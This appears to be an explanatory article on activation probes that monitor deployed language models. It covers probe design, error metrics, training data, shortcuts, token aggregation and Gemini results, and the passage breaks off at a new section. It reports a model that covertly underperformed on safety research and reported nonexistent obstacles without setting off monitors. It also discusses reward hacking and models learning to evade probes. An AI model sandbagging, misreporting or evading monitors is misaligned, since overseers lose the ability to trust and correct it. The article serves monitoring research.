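# Activation probes as low-cost monitors of deployed language models

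## What an activation probe is and how it differs from other monitors

An activation probe is a small classifier that reads a language model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally while it runs. The probe uses them to score some property of the text, such as how likely it is that a user wants help with a cyberattack. The model already computes its activations to answer, so a probe adds very little to the cost of running it. A developer can therefore afford to check every exchange, meaning the user's input and the model's response.

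Developers want monitors because they cannot yet train a model to refuse harmful requests reliably. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) gives this as the reason for working on monitors for Google's Gemini models. The obvious monitor is a second language model that reads everything the first one reads, but one as capable as the first can double the cost of the service.

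### From tokens to activations

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model first looks up a vector, a list of numbers, for each token. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step mixes information from earlier tokens into the vector at each position, a feed-forward network processes the result, and the layer adds both outputs to the vector it received. After the last layer, the model turns the final token's vector into a probability for every possible next token. It picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

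A token's activation at a given layer is the vector at its position after that layer. The word "bank" starts out with the same vector in every text. A few layers later, its activation differs between a passage about a loan and one about a river, because attention has mixed in information from earlier words. A large model produces an activation for every token at every layer, each containing thousands of numbers.

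Most monitoring probes read a single layer. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) used layer 31 of the 80 in Llama-3.3-70B. Kramár and colleagues used a layer from the middle of Gemini 2.5 Flash.

A simple classifier can find useful information in a network's activations because layers can make information about the input easier to use, although they cannot add any. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) illustrates this with a photograph of a lion and a printout of the image file's raw bytes. The bytes hold at least as much information as the photograph, but a person could recognize the danger only from the photograph. The paper also measures the effect in ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into categories. A linear classifier chose the wrong category 99% of the time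 when given the raw input and 31% of the time when given the output of the last block of layers.

In a smaller experiment in the same paper, Alain and Bengio attached probes to an untrained network for recognising handwritten digits, whose weights were still random. The probes' error fell from 8% to 2% across its layers. A probe can therefore do well on a property that the network has never learned anything about. Its success shows that the information is present in a form a simple rule can use, but not that the model uses it.

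### The simplest probe, worked by hand

The simplest design is the linear probe:

score = sigmoid(w·x + b)

Here x is the activation, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. The product w·x is the sum of the numbers in x, each multiplied by its weight. The sigmoid function, sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

Suppose a token's activation had only three numbers, x = (0.8, −1.5, 2.0), and the probe had weights w = (1.0, 0.4, 0.9) and constant b = −1.0. Then w·x = 0.8 − 0.6 + 1.8 = 2.0. Adding b gives 1.0, and sigmoid(1.0) is about 0.73. A second token with activation (0.5, 1.0, −1.0) gives w·x = 0.5 + 0.4 − 0.9 = 0, then −1.0 after adding b, and a score of about 0.27. If the monitor flags scores above a threshold of 0.5, it flags the first token but not the second.

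A text has many tokens, so the probe also needs an aggregation rule that combines the per-token results into one score. If the two tokens above made up the whole text, averaging their values of w·x would give 1.0, and the final score would be sigmoid(0) = 0.5, which is not above the threshold. Taking the maximum instead would give a score of 0.73 and trigger an alarm.

To train the probe, engineers run labelled harmful and harmless texts through the model, store the activations, and adjust w and b until harmful texts score near 1 and harmless ones near 0. The usual penalty, cross-entropy, is −ln(score) for a harmful example and −ln(1 − score) for a harmless one. A score of 0.73 gives a penalty of 0.31 if the example was harmful and 1.31 if it was harmless. This procedure is logistic regression. As Alain and Bengio point out, the problem is convex, so the search for good weights cannot get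 stuck in a poor local solution.

The model's weights stay fixed throughout. Alain and Bengio compare their probes to thermometers, which take a reading without affecting what they measure. When a probe serves as a monitor, the operator's system may cut off an answer based on its reading, but the model computes the same activations with or without the probe.

### Four kinds of monitor

Probes compete with three other kinds of monitor, and developers often combine them.

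| Monitor | What it reads | When it can act | Who can run it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation probe | The monitored model's activations | While the model processes the input, or at any token of the answer | Whoever runs the model and has access to its internals |
| Text classifier | The text of inputs or outputs | Before the answer, or while the answer appears | Anyone who holds the text |
| Language-model monitor | Text, tool calls and any other context that fits in a prompt | Before, during or after the answer, if the service can wait for a verdict | Anyone who holds the text |
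| Chain-of-thought monitor | The reasoning a model writes before it answers or acts | Between the reasoning and the answer or action | Anyone who can see the full reasoning |

A probe can act early because it sits inside the model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes activation classifiers, the company's term for probes, that can stop an unsafe answer while the model is still generating it.

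A text classifier is a separate model fine-tuned to label text. McKenzie and colleagues built theirs by replacing the final part of a language model, which predicts the next token, with a linear classifier and training the whole model on labelled examples. Like a probe, this classifier ends in a weighted sum of activations. But it has to process the text again to compute its own activations, and training can adapt all of its layers to the task, whereas a probe has to use the monitored model's activations as they are.

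A language-model monitor is a general model with a prompt that describes what to look for. It needs no training examples, which *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025) describes as its main advantage over a probe. However, it requires additional computation for every text it judges. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) reports that OpenAI used this type of monitor on its own coding agents. After each session ended, GPT-5.4 Thinking reviewed the agent's tool use and reasoning and passed suspicious cases to people.

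That system was also a chain-of-thought monitor, because it read the agent's reasoning. Reading the reasoning is useful because a plan may appear there before the model carries it out, but sometimes it does not. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, quotes OpenAI's account of a model that abandoned working solutions and reported nonexistent obstacles when it worked on safety research. In a coding test, it completed about 10% of the hidden grading items when the task was framed as safety research and about 16% when a matched task was framed as capabilities research. In most of the sessions where OpenAI first noticed the problem, the reasoning contained no obvious decision to underperform, and OpenAI's misalignment monitors did not flag it. An OpenAI researcher cautioned that there was no evidence of strategy behind this, and that the model might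 have found the tasks dubious without wanting to refuse openly. Cases like this, where the model's written output gives a monitor little evidence, are the main reason for wanting to read activations as well, though nobody has shown that a probe would have caught this one.

Some methods combine features of the four kinds. Anthropic has its Claude models judge their own conversations. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works. The system appends a short instruction after each response, and Claude replies with a verdict, the type of harm, a priority for human review and a one-sentence explanation. This is a language-model monitor, but like a probe it reuses computation that the model has already done for the conversation. Tillman and Mossing instead trained a probe, but first appended a question to the text, such as whether the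 passage contained violence, and used the activations that followed. They found that this "prompted probing" needed fewer labelled examples than an ordinary probe but more computation.

Which of these monitors someone can use depends on their access to the model. Customers of a closed model, one that runs only on its developer's servers, receive only text. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* lists what its users normally see: final responses, summaries of the reasoning and interactions with tools. Customers can run a text classifier or a language-model monitor on this text, but they can't build a probe without the model's activations or check reasoning they can't see in full. They could pass the text through an open model and train a classifier on that model's activations, but this would still be a text classifier, because it would use no information from inside the closed model.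 Open-weight models such as Llama don't have this restriction, so McKenzie and colleagues could build their probes without Meta's help.

### How to count a monitor's mistakes

Imagine a service that handles 10,000 exchanges in a day, of which 100 are harmful. At some fixed threshold its monitor produces these counts:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 80 | 20 | 100 |
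| Harmless | 99 | 9,801 | 9,900 |

The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that the monitor flags, here 99/9,900, or 1%. The false negative rate is the share of harmful cases that it misses, here 20/100, or 20%. Recall is one minus the false negative rate, or 80%. Because harmless cases far outnumber harmful ones, 99 of the 179 alarms are false even with a false positive rate of 1%.

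Lowering the threshold reduces false negatives but increases false positives. The monitor might then catch 95 of the 100 harmful exchanges and flag 990 of the 9,900 harmless ones, for a false negative rate of 5% and a false positive rate of 10%. Neither rate alone is enough to judge a monitor, since one that flags everything has a false negative rate of zero. Researchers therefore often fix the false positive rate, commonly at 1%, and report the recall at that rate.

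AUROC does not depend on a choice of threshold. It is the chance that a random harmful case scores above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. For example, if three harmful cases score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 and two harmless ones score 0.5 and 0.2, the harmful case scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. The name stands for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots recall against the false positive rate as the threshold changes.

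A monitor can have a high AUROC and still perform poorly in practice, because AUROC includes performance at thresholds that no service could use. McKenzie and colleagues trained probes to recognise "high-stakes" interactions, which are those that could have serious real-world consequences. Their preferred design reached a mean AUROC above 0.95 on development data, but on separate test data their best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes cases at a false positive rate of 1%.

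All these measures also depend on how harmful cases were identified. Zhang and colleagues report that self-assessment caught 78% of harmful conversations at a false positive rate of 1%, but they counted a conversation as harmful if a stronger language-model monitor had flagged it. A harmful conversation that both monitors failed to flag is therefore not counted as a miss.

### From diagnostic tool to safeguard

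Probing began as a way to study neural networks. Alain and Bengio used it on image classifiers to learn what each layer contributed and to find faults in badly built models. Researchers later applied the method to language models, and between 2023 and 2025 several proposed it for safety. McKenzie and colleagues cite Roger's 2023 work on probes for hazardous information and Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' 2025 work on probes for deception. By then, Tillman and Mossing, both at OpenAI, were comparing probes with prompted models as two common approaches to monitoring. In January 2026, Kramár and colleagues said their findings had informed probes running in the public versions of Gemini, and in July OpenAI listed activation classifiers among the new safeguards on two of its GPT-5.6 models.

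### Misuse and misalignment

Developers can use a probe to detect misuse or misalignment. Misuse is when a user tries to get the model's help with something harmful, such as a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Misalignment is when the model departs from what its developer or user intended. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* gives examples of misalignment that the company tests for: agents that get around explicit restrictions, models that conceal why they failed at a task, and agents that take destructive actions or expose sensitive data.

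Probes for misuse and misalignment use the same formula, but success at catching misuse is weak evidence that a probe can catch misalignment. Harmful requests are usually visible in the text, and developers can write or collect thousands of examples. Misaligned behaviour may look harmless in the text, and real examples of the worst kinds are scarce, which is a problem because probes learn from labelled data. Users can influence the activations only through the input, whereas training changes them directly. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, could therefore in principle produce a model that misbehaves without setting off the probe.

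Most of the evidence from large developers concerns misuse. The newsletter *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026) compared the probe papers that Anthropic and Google DeepMind had published by January 2026 and noted that both dealt with misuse and neither addressed the risk of a model learning to evade its probe.

The results on misalignment are newer and less settled. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports that models show a clear internal signal when they exploit flaws in how a task is scored instead of doing the task, and that probes can detect it. Goodfire sells tools for inspecting the insides of models, so independent replication would be useful. According to *Rogue AI agents*, a post on the forum LessWrong, deception probes did well in the UK AI Security Institute's research on models that deliberately underperform, while a monitor that saw only the models'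 outward behaviour got worse as the tasks became harder. The probes also did worse in later experiments with larger models and harder tasks.

OpenAI already uses probes at "Layer 0" of its internal monitoring, ahead of a language-model reviewer (OpenAI, *How we detect frontier model misalignment*, 2026). It does not yet rely on them to recognise kinds of misalignment it has not seen before. It is still assessing whether they can, and meanwhile sends the reviewer a random 5% of the traffic that the probes did not flag (Diario TI, *OpenAI*, 2026).

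## Deciding what the probe should flag and labelling the data

A probe learns whatever separates the harmful examples in its training data from the harmless ones, even if that is only a difference in wording. Its developer therefore has to decide what the probe should flag, how much text each label covers, and which harmless cases to include so that the probe learns not to flag them.

### What to flag

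The simplest target for a probe is a subject, such as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Few users of a general chatbot need detailed help with these weapons, so a developer can flag most of the subject and inconvenience relatively few people, including some chemists and biologists.

Flagging the whole subject doesn't work for cyberattacks, because the probe would also flag people who defend systems against them. It has to target harmful requests. Kramár and colleagues chose cyber misuse for their Gemini study partly because it is hard to detect. Attack prompts look very much like defensive security work and somewhat like ordinary coding requests, which are even more common.

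Deciding which requests are harmful is difficult even for a person. Anthropic, in its description of the classifiers that guard Claude Fable 5, sorts cyber requests into four classes:

- Prohibited use, such as developing ransomware, helps attackers far more than defenders.
- High-risk dual use includes penetration testing, in which professionals attack a system to find its weaknesses.
- Low-risk dual use, such as scanning publicly accessible systems, tends towards defence.
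- Benign use includes debugging, installing security patches and studying past vulnerabilities.

According to Anthropic, a legitimate high-risk request differs from a harmful one in who is doing the work and under what authorisation. The text may contain neither fact, and a user can lie about both, so more careful labelling cannot fully separate the two kinds of request. Anthropic expects to block the whole high-risk class until it can better limit access to people it knows to be legitimate. It also blocks many low-risk and benign requests near the boundary, as a "safety margin". But an alarm need not lead to a block. *Section 3*, an unofficial summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes probes that monitored three similar classes of use without blocking anything, because only vetted partners had access to the model.

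McKenzie and colleagues chose to flag high-stakes interactions, regardless of the user's intent. A request for medical advice counts because a bad answer could hurt the user, even though the user has done nothing wrong by asking. An alarm from this kind of probe is therefore a reason to examine the exchange more closely, but a poor reason to refuse the request.

For an agent, the probe's target may be an unauthorised act. Whether deleting a file is a violation depends on the agent's instructions and permissions in that session, so the labeller needs to know them. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised* reports that the language-model reviewer behind OpenAI's probes checks for such acts, as well as for deception and attempts to manipulate evaluations.

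Deception is hard to label because a false statement is a lie only if the model knows it is false. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) trained honesty probes on MASK, a benchmark that uses neutral questions to establish what the model believes, then pressures it to answer falsely. They kept only the questions that the model had answered correctly when asked neutrally, so that the probes would not learn to detect ignorance.

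### How much text to label

A label can describe a single input, an exchange, one step of an agent's work or a whole session.

| Unit | What the label can capture | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Input | What the user asked for | Whether the model refused or helped |
| Exchange | Whether the response gave harmful help | A plan spread over several exchanges |
| Agent step | A forbidden command or tool call | A harmful sequence of steps that each look harmless |
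| Session | How a request or plan developed | Which moment made it harmful |

Labelling smaller units of text allows earlier action. Kramár and colleagues label inputs, so their probe can raise an alarm before Gemini answers. A probe that classifies whole sessions may flag one only after the damage is done, though a running score can trigger an alarm sooner.

Even when a label covers only a user's latest message, the probe can draw on the earlier conversation, because the message's activations also reflect it. But this makes it harder to say which tokens a label applies to. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a paper on Anthropic's safeguards, points out that the beginning of a text can be harmless and become harmful only with what follows. If engineers labelled every token in such a text "harmful", they would train the probe to flag harmless openings.

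According to NDTV Profit, OpenAI's reviewer reads an agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use. If it finds something suspicious, an investigating agent can read earlier transcripts and reconstruct the sequence of events.

### The datasets in the Gemini study

Kramár and colleagues built nine sets of prompts to find out where a cyber-misuse probe fails. Four are harmless and five contain attacks.

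| Set | Contents | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts | Coding and chat traffic without personal data, and some of Gemini's own training data | Training, validation, test |
| Short hard negatives | Harmless security questions that resemble attacks | Training, test |
| Multi-turn hard negatives | Generated conversations about security that never become malicious | Training, test |
| Long ordinary prompts | Coding requests combined with whole code repositories | Test only |
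| Short attacks | Harmful requests of under 10,000 tokens | Training, validation, test |
| Multi-turn attacks | Generated conversations that begin harmlessly or ambiguously and become malicious | Training, test |
| Long attacks | Harmful requests placed among code repositories | Test only |
| Known jailbreaks | Short attacks altered with published methods of evading safeguards | Test only |
| Automated red teaming | Short attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro disguised in a narrative | Test only |

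Hard negatives are harmless examples that closely resemble harmful ones. A question about how a famous data breach happened, for instance, uses much of the vocabulary of an attack. Without such examples, a probe could do well by flagging everything about security. The multi-turn hard negatives serve the same purpose. They develop like the multi-turn attacks but stay legitimate.

The long ordinary prompts average over 900,000 tokens, close to Gemini's input limit. To make them, the researchers took coding requests and had Gemini recall related public code repositories, which they placed before or after each request. They made the long attacks in a similar way, with the harmful request at the start, at the end or just before the last repository. A probe therefore cannot identify the harmful long prompts by length alone.

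The test sets deliberately differ from the training data because traffic in a live service will differ from it too. The researchers trained on ordinary traffic from one Google product and used traffic from another for validation and testing. From the second product, they used only non-coding prompts for validation and only coding prompts for testing. They set the threshold using the validation data, so the test shows whether a threshold chosen on non-coding traffic also works on coding traffic. They left long prompts out of training because of the cost, so the long test sets show whether training on short examples is enough.

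Training examples that leak into a test can also make it look harder than it is. The researchers started with 2,147 long attack prompts, but 1,711 contained a request that also appeared in the short training data. Removing these left 436.

The paper's account of its data isn't fully consistent. An appendix lists 3,175 training examples: 1,928 short attacks, 1,206 ordinary prompts and 41 multi-turn attacks. It gives no separate count for the hard negatives, although the main text says that both kinds were in the training data. The appendix also gives validation counts for several sets that the main text reserves for testing. Anyone repeating the study would need to resolve these discrepancies first.

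Reporting each set separately shows large differences that an average would hide. The probe the researchers chose for further experiments flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts, 6.7% of short hard negatives and 11.5% of multi-turn hard negatives. The last figure is rough. Every error rate reported for that set is a multiple of 1/61, which suggests that it held only 61 conversations.

The same probe missed 8.6% of short attacks, 26% of multi-turn attacks and 42% of the automated red-teaming prompts, but only 2.4% of the known jailbreaks. Jailbreaks may have been easier to catch than plain attacks because the text they add is unusual. A low miss rate on published jailbreaks is therefore weak evidence that a probe will catch a well-disguised request.

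The researchers accept some false alarms on hard negatives. When they combine the error rates into one score, they weight the false positive rate on ordinary traffic 25 times as heavily as the rate on hard negatives, because they almost never want to flag ordinary users.

### Where the labels come from

Security experts selected and labelled the short attacks and short hard negatives for Gemini. Their judgement matters most when an attack and a hard negative look alike, but it is slow to obtain and can be wrong. Kramár and colleagues suspect that labelling errors explain some of the poor results.

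Real traffic shows what users write, and a service has plenty of it. Developers usually label every message in a random sample as harmless, which is correct for nearly all of them but can mislabel a rare attack. Harmful examples are much harder to find in real traffic.

Language models can write the missing examples, but certain words in their text may give away the label. When McKenzie and colleagues first asked GPT-4o for high-stakes and low-stakes messages, it relied too heavily on particular words to signal the difference. They then had it invent situations and write messages for each one in varied tones, lengths and languages. They also removed ambiguous examples and those that a simple word-counting classifier could label from words such as "minor" or "trivial".

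They also used GPT-4o to label their test data, and found high agreement when they checked a sample by hand. But they discarded ambiguous cases from the test data as well. Real users will send such cases, so the probes could perform worse in deployment than on the test.

Tyagi and Heimersheim studied what to do when few harmful examples exist. In one task, they trained probes to detect spam using only 1 to 10 spam emails. Training with 1,750 harmless emails, instead of equal numbers of harmless and spam emails, raised recall at a 1% false positive rate by about 9 percentage points on average for the five best probes. With 50 to 150 spam emails, the gain was only 1.5 points. When they tested the probes on text messages instead of emails, the extra harmless examples slightly reduced recall, so abundant harmless data from one source may not help much on another.

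They also had GPT-4o-mini write additional spam. Doubling the number of spam examples this way helped about as much as doubling the number of real ones. Using 10 or 20 times as many spam examples made the probes worse, and the researchers think this is because the probes began to learn GPT-4o-mini's style. Spam is an easy concept for a modern language model, so these numbers may not apply to rare misalignment.

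### Shortcuts and how to expose them

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but isn't the property the developer cares about. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) found that probes for malicious prompts relied heavily on shortcuts. The probes were over 98% accurate on new prompts from the datasets they had been trained on, but failed on harmful prompts from other datasets. One probe on Llama-3.1-70B was 99.4% accurate on prompts from its training datasets but recognised only 0.5% of the harmful prompts in a different collection.

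Wang and colleagues used several controls to find out why. They first trained a classifier that only counted words and short phrases. Its accuracy was between 84% and 100%, usually above 95%, so vocabulary alone was nearly enough to separate the datasets. The probes' high accuracy was therefore no evidence that they detected anything beyond vocabulary, though this doesn't prove that they relied on it.

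GPT-4o then replaced the harmful content of each prompt while keeping its grammar and length. For example, a request for instructions to make a bomb became a request for instructions to make bread. A probe on Llama-3.1-8B correctly classified only 21% of one set of these rewrites as harmless. After GPT-4o paraphrased the same harmless requests to change their form, the figure rose to 96%, because the probe had learned how harmful prompts were phrased.

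The last control used harmless questions that contain alarming words, such as how to "kill" a Python process, which means stopping a program. The probes flagged between 40% and 80% of these questions.

The training data partly explains these failures. The harmless examples were general instructions and questions, and none were written to resemble the attacks, so phrasing reliably predicted the label. Training on harmless rewrites would remove that shortcut, although others could remain. A developer also needs to keep some rewrites out of training for testing, since a probe can learn the ones it has seen.

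A probe can learn shortcuts that are harder to notice than vocabulary. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) examines probes meant to distinguish true statements from false ones. In ordinary data, a true answer is often also likely and compliant with the user's request. When the researchers tested the probes on data where the true answer was unlikely and went against the user's request, some that had previously done well performed worse than chance. A new probe trained on data that separated the three properties did much better.

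*Probing the Probes* (2025) describes a way to look for unanticipated shortcuts. The method trains a second probe to detect features that correlate with a concept but aren't necessary for it. If the two probes are very similar, the original probe's accuracy probably depends on those features.

### Rules instead of one broad label

Another response is to stop training on broad labels such as "cybercrime". In *GAVEL*, Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026) train a detector for 23 smaller elements, such as making a threat, creating content and the topic of taxation, and combine these elements with logical rules. The paper appeared at ICLR, and SC Media's *New AI security approach analyzes model internals* covers its presentation at the security conference Black Hat USA 2026.

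The researchers collect short texts for each element, prompt the language model to revise each text while thinking about that element, and record activations from several layers as it writes. They then train the detector, a small neural network, on 300 examples per element to estimate which elements are present at each token. The detector is a probe in the broad sense, though more complex than a linear probe.

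The rules then define misuse. Two of them are:

tax scam = threatens AND taxation

phishing = creates content AND (tells someone to click or enter something OR tells someone to provide something OR personal information)

A conversation about filing a tax return contains taxation but no threat, so it doesn't trigger the first rule. A conversation in which the model poses as a tax official and threatens someone contains both, so it does. The two elements don't have to occur at the same token. In most of the experiments, an element counted as present for the rest of the conversation once any token had triggered it.

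This design lets a developer change a rule without retraining the detector, as long as the elements the new rule needs already exist. The system can also explain an alarm by showing the rule and the tokens that triggered it. Developers can share rules and example texts, much as security teams share rules for detecting malware, but each has to train a detector on its own model's activations.

Rozenfeld and colleagues tested GAVEL on Mistral-7B, a small open model, with nine kinds of misuse. For each kind, GPT-4.1 also wrote 500 harmless conversations on closely related topics. A classifier trained on the broad categories wrongly flagged 7% of these on average, and 35% in the phishing category. GAVEL wrongly flagged at most 2% in any category. The difference in AUROC was smaller, with 0.99 for GAVEL and 0.97 for the classifier.

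GAVEL flagged 8.8% of the ordinary, harmless conversations from one public collection and 0.8% from another. The first rate is too high for a monitor that blocks answers, and well above the rate on the hard negatives, which were supposed to be harder. GPT-4.1 wrote both the hard negatives and the training texts, which may have made low rates on the hard negatives easier to achieve.

A precise rule can still flag the wrong content. The rule for election propaganda fires whenever the model creates content about electoral politics, so it would also flag a neutral guide to voting. A broad classifier could make the same mistake, but a reviewer can find this one by reading the rule.

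## Choosing the layer, the architecture and the training loss

Two probes trained on the same labelled examples can perform very differently. In the Gemini study, one design missed 99% of the attacks in very long prompts and another missed 3%, largely because they combined token scores differently. A developer also has to decide which layers the probe reads and which mistakes training should penalise most.

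### One layer or several

Nobody has a rule for choosing the best layer in advance. Kramár and colleagues used the middle layer, while McKenzie and colleagues chose theirs by cross-validation, repeatedly training on part of the data and testing on the rest. Tillman and Mossing compared several evenly spaced layers of a ChatGPT-4o model and got the best results about three quarters of the way through. These studies used different models and tasks, so a developer starting on a new model should test layers at a few depths.

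A probe can also read several layers at once. Engineers join the layers' activations end to end and train a linear probe on the resulting vector. For example, three layers with 4,000 numbers each give a vector of 12,000 numbers. Anthropic's probe in *Constitutional Classifiers++* reads every layer of Claude Sonnet 4.

To test this choice, the researchers used about 7,000 exchanges in which people tried to extract information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They set each probe's threshold to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot traffic. About 1.4% of attacks succeeded when the probe used all layers, and more succeeded with every smaller selection of layers they tested. The true success rate may be higher, because the researchers counted an attack as stopped if the probe raised an alarm at any point, even late in the response.

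Reading extra layers adds little computation to a probe. The paper estimates that a probe on all layers of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Running a separate model with 4 billion parameters takes about 8 billion operations per token.

Training is harder because activations take up so much space. If each activation holds 4,000 two-byte numbers, one layer's activations for a million-token prompt fill 8 gigabytes, and those of 46 layers fill 368 gigabytes. Kramár and colleagues used a single layer, so they could save its activations to disk and reuse them for each new design. Anthropic's engineers found it faster to run the language model again during training than to move stored activations. This also let them test several versions of the probe on each fresh batch.

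Kramár and colleagues did not test all-layer probes, so it is unclear whether using more layers would have helped on Gemini. A compromise is to sample a few layers. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) used six layers, spread evenly between 30% and 90% of the model's depth, to detect false statements that a model believes to be false. Its simplest design trains a separate linear probe on each layer and averages those with a training loss below 0.6. A probe that always outputs 0.5 has a loss of about 0.69, so this rule drops layers from which the probe learned little. The most complex design, the "axial" probe, is a small transformer that combines information first across tokens and then across layers.

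Developers can also choose where within a layer to read. Most probes use the residual stream, the running vector that passes from layer to layer. A probe can instead read the output of a layer's attention step or feed-forward network before the layer adds it to that vector. He, Sel and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, found that both outputs worked consistently better than the residual stream. They chose the attention outputs for biology and the feed-forward outputs for chemistry based on their test results.

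### Combining the scores of many tokens

Suppose a prompt contains 100,000 harmless tokens and, somewhere among them, 50 adjacent harmful ones. The probe gives each harmless token a raw score of −2 and each harmful token +6. The raw score is w·x + b before the sigmoid, so a raw score above zero gives a final score above 0.5.

The probe scores the harmful passage close to 1, since sigmoid(6) is 0.998. But the mean of all the raw scores is (−200,000 + 300)/100,050, or about −2, so the final score is sigmoid(−2), or about 0.12, and the prompt passes.

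The table compares five aggregation rules on this prompt, where s is a token's raw score. The last column gives the result when only one token in the prompt scores +6, such as an alarming word in a harmless document.

| Rule | Formula | 50 adjacent tokens at +6 | One token at +6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | sum of s / number of tokens | −2.0 | −2.0 |
| Exponential moving average | highest e, where e = 0.5 × s + 0.5 × previous e | +6.0 | +2.0 |
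| Attention | sum of (a × s) / sum of a, where a is a learned weight | −1.6 | −2.0 |
| MultiMax, with one head | highest s | +6.0 | +6.0 |
| Maximum of rolling means | highest mean of s over ten consecutive tokens | +6.0 | −1.2 |

The mean treats every token equally, so a long harmless text can drown out a short harmful passage.

An exponential moving average gives the newest token half the weight, the one before it a quarter, and so on. The monitor keeps the highest value the average reaches. This finds the harmful passage, but one alarming token is enough to push the average above zero.

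An attention probe learns how much weight to give each token. It has two learned vectors, q and v. The product v·x gives a token's score, and exp(q·x) gives its weight a. If each harmful token gets 100 times the weight of a harmless one, as in the table, a prompt with 50 harmful tokens and 100 harmless ones scores +5.8. With 100,000 harmless tokens, the same 50 harmful tokens have less than 5% of the total weight, and the score falls to −1.6. An attention probe can therefore work well on short prompts and fail on long ones, even if it scores the harmful passage the same way in both.

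MultiMax replaces the weighted average with the highest score, so a long stretch of harmless text can't dilute it. The probe has several "heads", each with its own v, and adds up their highest scores, which may come from different tokens. For Gemini's attention and MultiMax probes, a small neural network also transformed each activation before the heads scored it.

The maximum of rolling means takes the average over each short window and keeps the highest. In the example, it is the only rule that flags the harmful passage and ignores the single token. McKenzie and colleagues introduced it for probes, using a window of 40 tokens. Kramár and colleagues combined it with attention by taking a weighted average inside each ten-token window instead of a plain one.

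All five rules can run while a text grows. An attention probe needs to store only the current average A and the total weight Z for each head, even though each new token changes all the shares. When a token with weight a and score s arrives, Z increases by a, and A increases by (a/Z) × (s − A), using the new Z. A rolling mean needs only the scores in the current window and the highest average so far.

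The order of combining and scoring can also matter. Tyagi and Heimersheim combined the activations into one vector before scoring it. With a linear probe, both orders give the same answer for a mean, but not for a maximum. The two tokens from the earlier example, (0.8, −1.5, 2.0) and (0.5, 1.0, −1.0), had raw scores of 1.0 and −1.0, so the highest score is 1.0. Taking the highest number in each position first gives the vector (0.8, 1.0, 2.0), whose raw score of 2.0 is higher than either token's. Tillman and Mossing found that taking the maximum of ordinary activations in this way made their probes worse.

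### Results on Gemini's long prompts

Kramár and colleagues used only short prompts to train most of their probes and to set the thresholds.

| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 13.69% | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Linear, exponential moving average | 11.37% | 1.73% | 13.55% |
| Attention | 9.98% | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| MultiMax, 20 heads | 9.51% | 0.0% | 82.14% |
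| Rolling means with attention (selected) | 8.58% | 3.03% | 1.23% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 9.40% | 1.34% | 1.17% |

The designs performed fairly similarly on short attacks, but on long ones they failed in the ways expected from the arithmetic. Nearly all the rates for long attacks are multiples of 1/231, which suggests a test set of 231 prompts. If so, the mean probe missed 229, the attention probe 203 and the selected probe 7.

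The 20-head MultiMax probe caught every long attack but flagged 82% of the harmless long prompts. A probe that takes a maximum over tokens is more likely to raise a false alarm as the text gets longer. If one harmless token in a million scored above the threshold at random, a prompt of 1,000 tokens would trigger an alarm 0.1% of the time and a prompt of 900,000 tokens about 59% of the time. Averaging over ten tokens makes these false alarms rarer, because several neighbouring tokens have to score high together.

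The 82% figure partly reflects the choice of threshold. When the researchers gave missed attacks less weight in setting it, the same design flagged 23% of harmless long prompts and missed 0.9% of long attacks. The threshold does not explain the mean probe's result, however. With the same change, that probe missed every long attack, and the attention probe missed 92%.

The selected probe, which used rolling means, missed 42% of the automated red-teaming prompts. A version trained the same way that took the maximum over single tokens missed 23%, and its weighted error over all the test sets was also slightly lower, at 2.50% against 2.64%. The researchers preferred the rolling means because the other version's results were much less certain.

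They may also have underestimated linear probes. When they repeated their comparison on public datasets with an open model, their linear probe reached a median AUROC of 0.81, while earlier researchers had reached 0.94 with logistic regression. They attribute the gap to training settings they had tuned for much larger probes. Better settings might have improved the linear results on short Gemini prompts, but could hardly have prevented averaging from diluting the signal from 50 tokens among a million.

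For short texts, averaging can be the better choice. McKenzie and colleagues got their best results with attention, mean and "softmax" probes. A softmax probe is like an attention probe but weights each token by its own score. Rules based on a maximum generally did worse. The researchers suggest this is because whether an interaction is high-stakes often depends on the whole conversation, while a maximum reflects only part of it. The maximum rules did almost as well on one set of medical dialogues, where a few specific words may decide the label.

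These options have become a common starting point. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) compares the mean, the last token, attention and a maximum of 16-token rolling means on an open Qwen model. A developer can easily include all four in a first test, provided the test contains texts as long as those the service will receive.

### Training on long prompts, choosing seeds and automated search

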